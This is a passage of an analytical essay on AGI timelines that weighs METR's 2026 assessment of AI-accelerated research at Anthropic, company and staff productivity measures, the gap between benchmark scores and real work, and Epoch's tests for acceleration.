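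To bring AGI within five years, a take-off would also have to start early enough. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the recent pace and the window closes at the end of 2031. If nothing speeds up until the end of 2029, seven years of progress must fit into the last two, an average of three and a half times the recent pace. That is quite possible on Davidson and Houlden's numbers. If nothing speeds up until the end of 2030, six years of progress must fit into one, which is considerably less likely. Anyone who expects a take-off to close that ten-year gap in time should therefore expect AI to be doing most AI research by about 2029 or 2030. If it isn't, Bouchard's premise will have held for this window, even if a take-off comes later.

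## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Bouchard saw no evidence of a coming take-off in early 2025, but outsiders then had hardly any way to look for such evidence. Most frontier AI research happens inside a few companies, which don't normally show anyone how fast their unreleased models are improving. In 2026, Anthropic made an exception for METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

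METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that most of the speedup probably came from using AI to do the research. If both conclusions are right, there is now some evidence pointing to a take-off.

### What METR saw

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to a list that thezvi quotes from the report, they saw:

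- the scores of unreleased models on internal benchmarks, with sample tasks
- figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees on a fixed range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share with METR. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies do give it access to their models.

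METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all its evidence, including some it could not publish, METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

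This may be why the public ECI shows a nearly steady pace up to June 2026. Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

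People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In the growth model, take-off begins when AI does all the research, so Anthropic had not reached that point.

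METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, chips for experiments, or new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant bottleneck. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in the result.

The assessors wrote that a large acceleration would be surprising, since new ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. They had not set out to confirm a popular view inside METR. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The large effect they reported deserves some weight because they had expected a small one, although several of the project's members still disagree among themselves about the evidence.

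### The redactions

In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been cut, what it broadly concerned, and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

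McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive for a company worried about the pace of AI, though it also suits a company about to sell shares. The cuts prevent readers from checking what drives the speed-up, which is the most important part.

The redactions leave outsiders with more reason to trust that Anthropic sped up than to trust any particular account of why. METR's estimate of a factor of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, and METR could publish it with its margin of error. The 80% figure is a judgement about causes, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is responsible.

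METR describes much of its unpublished evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to fit it together. Thezvi infers, perhaps correctly, that METR's unpublished case is stronger than its published one, but this evidence shouldn't make anyone much more confident than METR is.

### How firm the factor of two is

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows for scatter in the scores, but the result also depends on how one analyses them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, which is the difference between hardly any speedup and the company doing almost three years' work in one.

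The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of an industry that is accelerating more slowly, or its earlier pace may have been low, so that some of the speed-up is catching up. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. If a normal pace for those years would have been 25% higher, the factor of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5.

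However, 1.4 may be too low for the industry, because METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not those of its rivals. It is still the better figure for forecasting when somebody will build AGI, because whichever company is ahead sets the frontier, regardless of Anthropic's earlier position.

A single jump could also produce much of the effect. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought as much progress as the old trend would have brought in over eight. The time horizon would have risen from 12 hours to 87, almost three doublings, though 87 hours is well beyond what METR's tasks can confirm. If the jump was a one-off that added six extra months of progress, Anthropic would have made 18 months of progress in a year, a speed-up of 1.5, without any change in its underlying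 pace.

The later models count against this explanation. After a one-off jump, the average speed-up should shrink as the period gets longer. Six extra months of progress would double the pace over half a year, but raise it by only a third over a year and a half. Anthropic's estimates rose instead. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report. The Haiku card then gave 1.7, and METR's figure with the newest models was 1.9. These estimates overlap within their margins of error and share most of their data, so they are weak evidence of a continuing rise, but a single lucky model would not be expected to produce this pattern.

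A more serious limitation is that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR says it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. A company whose AI writes better training environments for checkable problems might double its pace on those problems and improve much less at everything else.

METR also gives reasons why it might be underestimating the speed-up. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, AI may soon take over more research tasks, and the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. On balance, a real acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, and a factor of two is a fair central estimate. There is less evidence for the industry as a whole, where the factor is probably smaller.

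### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasons in three steps from a doubled pace to a roughly tenfold research uplift.

1. **From progress to software.** Software has to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose it normally accounts for a share s of progress. Doubling the total then requires software to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast, which is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
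2. **From software to labour.** With equal weights for labour and experiments, and no additional chips, the uplift has to be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9.
3. **From the start to today.** Easy ideas run out sooner while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so merely holding the new pace takes an ever larger uplift. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

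The argument depends most on the second step, because squaring turns a modest acceleration into a huge one. To show this effect, the table applies the first two steps to different estimates of the speed-up, assuming that AI causes 80% of each acceleration and that software accounts for 60% of ordinary progress. The last three columns give the research uplift needed for three different weights of labour, before adjusting for used-up ideas.

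| Speed-up of progress | AI's part alone | Faster software progress due to AI | Uplift if labour has two thirds of the weight | Uplift if labour has half | Uplift if labour has one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.53 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.20 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 3.53 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 44 |

At METR's central estimate, the result more than triples between the lightest and heaviest weights on experiments, and nobody has measured those weights well. With equal weights and other laboratories' models included, the uplift is only 2.4-fold, which would be impressive but far below tenfold.

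More chips for experiments would also lower the figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments are a separate use of chips. If Anthropic had twice the experiment compute it would have had at its old growth rate, making software improve 2.5 times as fast would take about three times the labour instead of six.

*My picture of the present in AI* applies the same reasoning forwards, starting from an earlier and smaller uplift. It estimates that AI made engineers at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Cotra's arithmetic with equal weights gives about the same result, an overall speedup of 1.16 to 1.21 times, if all research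 labour is assumed to be 1.6 times as fast. The two sides of this dispute therefore mostly share a model and disagree about what uplift to put into it.

METR's finding also bears on the objection that the supply of chips will limit research. In the strictest version of this objection, even infinite labour only doubles research input, so AI labour could not have made software progress 2.2 times as fast, which the table requires for a speed-up of 1.9. Anyone who holds this version has to reject either METR's central estimate or its view that AI is the main cause. The lower estimate of 1.4 is compatible with the strict version, but would need a labour uplift of about 3.3, compared with 2.4 under Cotra's version.

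### What staff report about themselves

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Cotra says this is surprisingly close to her figure of 10.

The match is weaker support than it looks. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The two numbers also aren't fully independent, since METR counted interviews and surveys among the evidence consistent with AI having doubled the pace, and Cotra started from that doubling.

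Self-reported uplift at Anthropic has been rising quickly. Heavy users of an earlier model reported a median of 2 and a mean above 3, according to wunan on the forum LessWrong. A March 2026 poll of 130 research staff found a median of about 4 for Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. The Indian Express reports that the October average of 12 was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which implies a figure of about 6 for that model.

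A mean can't be compared directly with a median, because a few enthusiasts who answer 50 can raise the mean a lot. If October's mean was 50% higher than the median, as it roughly was among those earlier users, the median would have been closer to 8.

Each of these figures met with disbelief. One reply to wunan's post pointed to an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that, taken literally, the fourfold claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post called a gain that large very unlikely and said that believing in it would radically shorten the author's forecast.

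METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of staff surveys on similar grounds. Its May review of the company's February risk report found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was a problem, and earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

People also confuse speed with value. In a separate METR (2026) survey that month, respondents typically said that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Somebody who finishes five minor analyses in the time of one may be five times as fast but only slightly more useful. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times a year later. These estimates also rise, but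 far more slowly than those in the Slack polls.

An estimate based on output avoids asking people to judge their own productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies if coding is only part of a researcher's job. Every model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. But he assumed that code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, and coding agents can be wordy. If they use twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold gain is only fourfold. Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

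If labour has half the weight and software accounts for 60% of progress, a true twelvefold uplift would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast at first, and somewhat less once the easy ideas had been used up. That is within METR's range, so the polls can't be dismissed as absurd. But a threefold to fivefold uplift would fit METR's central estimate about as well if labour has at least half the weight, and it doesn't depend on employees accurately judging their own productivity.

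### The companies' own measures

Anthropic published its first broad set of measurements in June. *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research and finds that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

On the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware, which highlighted both figures, notes that Anthropic reported all of this itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

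The code-speed test shows why gains on such measures don't easily turn into faster progress. It starts with code that has plenty of room for improvement. Engineers have already spent years improving a laboratory's real training code, so nobody should expect to make it 52 times as fast.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement by comparing the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model proposed the better step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is progress in research taste, which many sceptics expect AI to acquire last. However, choosing the next step in someone else's project is much easier than choosing the project.

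Anthropic was more guarded in its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3% (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Since the newer Mythos model scored lower than the older one, the test must be noisy or fairly narrow, which makes Model 2's eight-point gain over Mythos Preview hard to interpret.

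METR reviewed this report too, with access to a private version, and found that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement may come partly from different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with AI to the same research without it, while METR compared the current pace to the pace before October 2025. By METR's central estimates, causes other than AI would alone have raised the pace to 1.18 times its old level, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. Progress could therefore be almost twice as fast as before even if AI alone had not doubled its speed.

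The exact wording matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold based on a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version says the company crosses this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

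She may be right, but METR's estimate doesn't prove it. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. A faster stretch within that period would raise the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Its own models made the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027.

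The index measures who leads the work, which is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The uplifts in Cotra's calculation therefore require AI to help a great deal with the research that people still lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that it does. Todd's curve could reach a high percentage while a few tasks that still need people limit the overall speed.

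There is much less evidence from other companies, since METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also claims strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the intern goal, and such a system could exist whether the overall pace of progress had doubled or barely changed.

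### What a doubled pace would do in five years

A steady 1.9-fold speed-up would fit nine and a half years of progress at the old rate into five. Someone who thought in 2025 that AGI was eight years away at the existing pace should then expect it in a little over four. With a 1.4-fold speed-up, the same progress would take 5.7 years, just outside the five-year window. If they thought AGI was forty years away, neither speed-up would bring it within five years.

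Cotra's third step, however, implies that the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace of progress at double. If AI stopped becoming more useful to researchers, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find. If AI's usefulness grows faster than ideas become harder to find, the pace will rise above double. A constant speed-up is therefore not as cautious an assumption as it appears, because the pace would stay near double for several years only if these two trends remained almost exactly in balance.

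## Whether benchmark gains show up in real work

The most defensible version of the claim that AI progress has been modest is now that AI has become only modestly more useful. A sceptic can hold this view while accepting that benchmark scores have risen sharply, and even that Anthropic has doubled its pace on well-specified tasks. Ramez Naam, a usually optimistic technology writer, has made the most detailed case for it.

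In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He still expected very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and said he could be wrong. Part of his evidence was OpenAI's records of its own research. On his reading, OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time without help only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length hardly changed in the first half of 2026.

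### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI estimates how long a person would need for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents, and how often the agents finish them unaided. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026), an update to a September post of the same name, reported that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

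Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

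In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimated that OpenAI's agents complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. This is higher than OpenAI's own figures imply, because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. Google DeepMind had released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, showing a figure of about 9 minutes. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend, but it matters because a second company, with different models and staff, got a result of the same order of magnitude. The difference between 9 and 16 minutes is little evidence of which company's models are better, since their researchers assign different work.

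Naam estimated that extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, or about nine hours and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

The factor of 33 comes from comparing real work with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The longest 80% horizon METR had actually measured, for Claude Mythos Preview, was 3.1 hours, or about 12 times OpenAI's figure. The factor of 12 understates the gap because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI was using in October. Still, part of the factor of 33 depends on assuming that METR's trend continued after METR could no longer measure it reliably.

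### Why the same hour is harder at work

Benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that at work, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. An agent might have to make a failing test pass in a benchmark, whereas a researcher might ask it why a training run has become slower, and the cause might be a change that a colleague made without telling anyone.

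When METR introduced the time horizon, it listed several differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*: a program has to be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. These differences are a good reason to expect shorter horizons on real work. But a model whose horizon on clean tasks grows from minutes to hours has still gained something that most jobs need, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

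Who is timed may matter even more than messiness. METR times people who are new to a task, and such people took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, this difference alone reduces Naam's factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. At four months per doubling, the remaining gap is three to eleven months of progress. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold and considers that too small to explain the discrepancy, but it probably explains most of it, though not all.

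*AI 2027* also has a partial defence, which Naam acknowledges. Its chart used the kind of task length that METR measures, and it warned that real tasks might differ greatly.

METR has been looking for measures closer to real work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In 82 steps since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

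METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that was confirmed by checking. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

The best agent's 1.5% gain is small next to the 52-fold gain in Anthropic's code-speed test. But it would have taken a person about 24 hours, or three working days, on a problem that experts had been optimising for two years. Models from a year earlier did no useful work on it. METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, so the exact crossover point is uncertain too.

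METR's latest evaluations of public models also support fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Whether the gap is widening

A constant gap would matter little for a five-year forecast. A factor of 33 is roughly five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

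The result depends on the choice of 80%. METR's curve has two unknowns, so OpenAI's success rates for its two longest bands are just enough to fit it, if we use each band's midpoint as its length.

| Success without help | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time | Time from October to 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 1.7 years |
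| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 11 years |

Measured at a 50% success rate, agents improved on real work almost as fast as they have been improving on benchmarks, but at 80% they barely improved. At these rates, week-long tasks are less than two years away at 50% success and more than a decade away at 80%.

The second row, however, is sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had completed 32% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% figure would have been 28 minutes, with a doubling time of six months. The lower score would have made the agents look better because it would have made the fitted curve steeper. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem. Naam used monthly figures for tasks of several lengths, so his estimate is based on more than two points, but it covers only a few months.

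Naam's figure of 16 minutes matches the table's partly by luck, because he adjusted the success rates and the table uses unadjusted ones. If one task in ten was impossible as assigned, the table's October figure rises to 26 minutes. Bad assignments can therefore explain part of the shortfall at 80%, but far from all of it.

The choice of tasks also changes over time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. Researchers who learn which tasks agents do well will give them more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. Changes in delegation can also make improvement look smaller than it is. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving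 AI* (2026) reports that researchers have been giving agents more complex work, so a better model may get harder problems within the same time band.

How often an agent must succeed to be useful depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, trying it first takes 3.3 hours on average, because the person usually has to do the task anyway. At 46% the average falls to 2.6 hours, and at 80% to 1.6. The improvement from March to October would have turned a small loss of time into a small saving. When a program can do the checking, even a 23% success rate is useful, so AI may speed up parts of AI research long before it can be trusted to do client work unsupervised.

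### Faster coding and finished software

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to save them time and believed afterwards that it had.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its productivity result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that new data suggest more recent models do speed developers up materially, but it also calls this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will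 find no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three agents each take two hours on separate tasks while the developer does something else, the time per task looks long even though the developer has saved most of a day. METR has been looking for other methods, such as having a program analyse transcripts of agents' work.

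Even a large gain in coding may do little for the people who use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If coding is a little over a third of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast makes the whole release only 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the work is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing.

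The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers software the best precedent for automated research. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They still need engineers, though a year earlier people had hoped or feared that this much automation would make engineers obsolete. The companies ship software moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects that even when AI can do every task that someone can write down, people will keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

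OpenAI's records show a similar contrast between activity and results. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae. No one thinks research is going 11 times as fast, and the researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

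### What people will give up for AI

Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers don't usually increase their spending this fast on a product that has hardly improved.

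The rising rate is weaker evidence of acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing after it caught up with OpenAI. He also noted that the rental price of AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after historically falling about 30% a year. This suggests that customers wanted more AI than the companies could supply.

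Revenue can greatly understate or overstate how useful AI is. Todd estimates that an agent can do an hour of coding for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person, so competition may keep the price far below the value of the work. Revenue can overstate usefulness because customers also pay for failed attempts, and a company may buy AI mainly because its rivals have.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. These trades were hypothetical, but respondents had to consider the value of the whole team's work. The implied gain is substantial, though far below the twelvefold uplift in Anthropic's Slack polls.

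Sceptics point out that AI has so far had little visible effect on productivity or employment across the economy, but this is to be expected at its present scale. Suppose AI companies together earn $100 billion a year and their customers get five dollars of value for every dollar they spend. The benefit is $500 billion, or less than half a percent of world output, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. After two more years of fourfold annual growth, the benefit would be $8 trillion, or about 7% of present output, which would be hard to miss. The lack of a visible effect is therefore weak evidence against AI's usefulness now, but it would become strong evidence if revenue kept growing and productivity didn't.

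Employment is harder to interpret than productivity. An employer whose programmers become 30% more productive may hire fewer of them, or may have them build software that used to be too expensive. Steady employment could therefore reflect either a small productivity gain or a large one that increased demand for software.

The number of firms using AI has also grown slowly compared with revenue, which can happen if existing users spend much more. Among OpenAI researchers who use coding agents, the median researcher's usage rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. The October rate would total $600,000 over 250 working days.

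### Slow adoption, unreliable models or missing abilities

Three explanations fit high scores and modest results. They have very different implications for AGI within five years.

Adoption may be slow because a company can have a capable model and still lack the permissions, records and procedures to use it. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, AGI could exist for years before it appears in economic statistics. But slow adoption doesn't explain OpenAI's figures well. Its researchers use agents heavily and know them as well as anyone does, yet agents still fail at more than half of the researchers' two- to four-hour tasks.

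Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time, when reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. An agent that usually works may save little time if nobody can tell which of its results are wrong. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's agents can produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. If unreliability is the main obstacle, agents could suddenly become more useful once errors are rare enough, as coding agents did at the end of 2025.

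Models may be unable to do much of what jobs require. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. More efficient learning wouldn't usually help, because much of the data doesn't exist, and automated researchers couldn't build good simulations of work they don't yet understand. If this is right, even a large acceleration in AI research might have little effect on most occupations.

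Some evidence fits this last explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for that measure and could easily have missed an acceleration. OpenAI's breakdown fits less well, because agents did better at communication, which is hard to score automatically, than at building infrastructure or writing code for serving models. The communication tasks may have been easier or graded more leniently, but the lack of a checkable answer can't be the only thing that makes work hard for models.

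Repeating the same real task would help separate unreliability from missing abilities. An unreliable agent succeeds on some attempts, so more attempts and better checking should help, while an agent without a necessary ability fails every time. METR saw both patterns when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted METR's benchmark tasks. Tracking which kinds of work always fail across model generations would show whether developers are supplying the missing abilities, since the same kinds would keep failing if they weren't.

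The effect of slow adoption is easier to isolate, by giving willing users full access and measuring what they finish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies record how researchers spend their time and how research spending is split between people and computing. If agents are replacing research labour, researchers should save more time by delegating work than they spend checking it, and computing should take up a growing share of the budget. Heavy use of agents without either change would suggest a problem with the models.

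The best tests so far outside AI companies are rather odd. Wiblin describes a simulated vending-machine business, a group of agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Adoption isn't an obstacle in these tests, because the organisers have already put the models in charge. The tests also require many abilities that developers can't easily train with automatic scoring, so if the AI managers improved steadily with each new model, that would suggest models can learn more than they have practised.

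## What trend evidence would settle the question

Two or three good results in a row could be luck on any measure of progress, including how well each new AI model manages a shop. A model that scores above the old trend line may be the first sign of faster progress, or just an unusually good model on an unchanged trend.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to tell the two apart in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each, from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest). One of the others was a pair of straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it.

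A flexible curve almost always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it can bend to match them. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the next six months, and recorded the error. Then it added the next model and repeated this. If the next two models score 145 and 150, a line that predicted 142 and 144 has a typical error (root mean square) of 4.7 points. A curve that predicted 146 and 153 is more accurate, with an error of 2.2.

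Epoch repeated the test with the data prepared in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster when it isn't. It also left out one model at a time to see whether that changed which curve performed best.

The pair of lines did best across three of the four measures, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. The single straight line did best only on WeirdML. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't been training them for.

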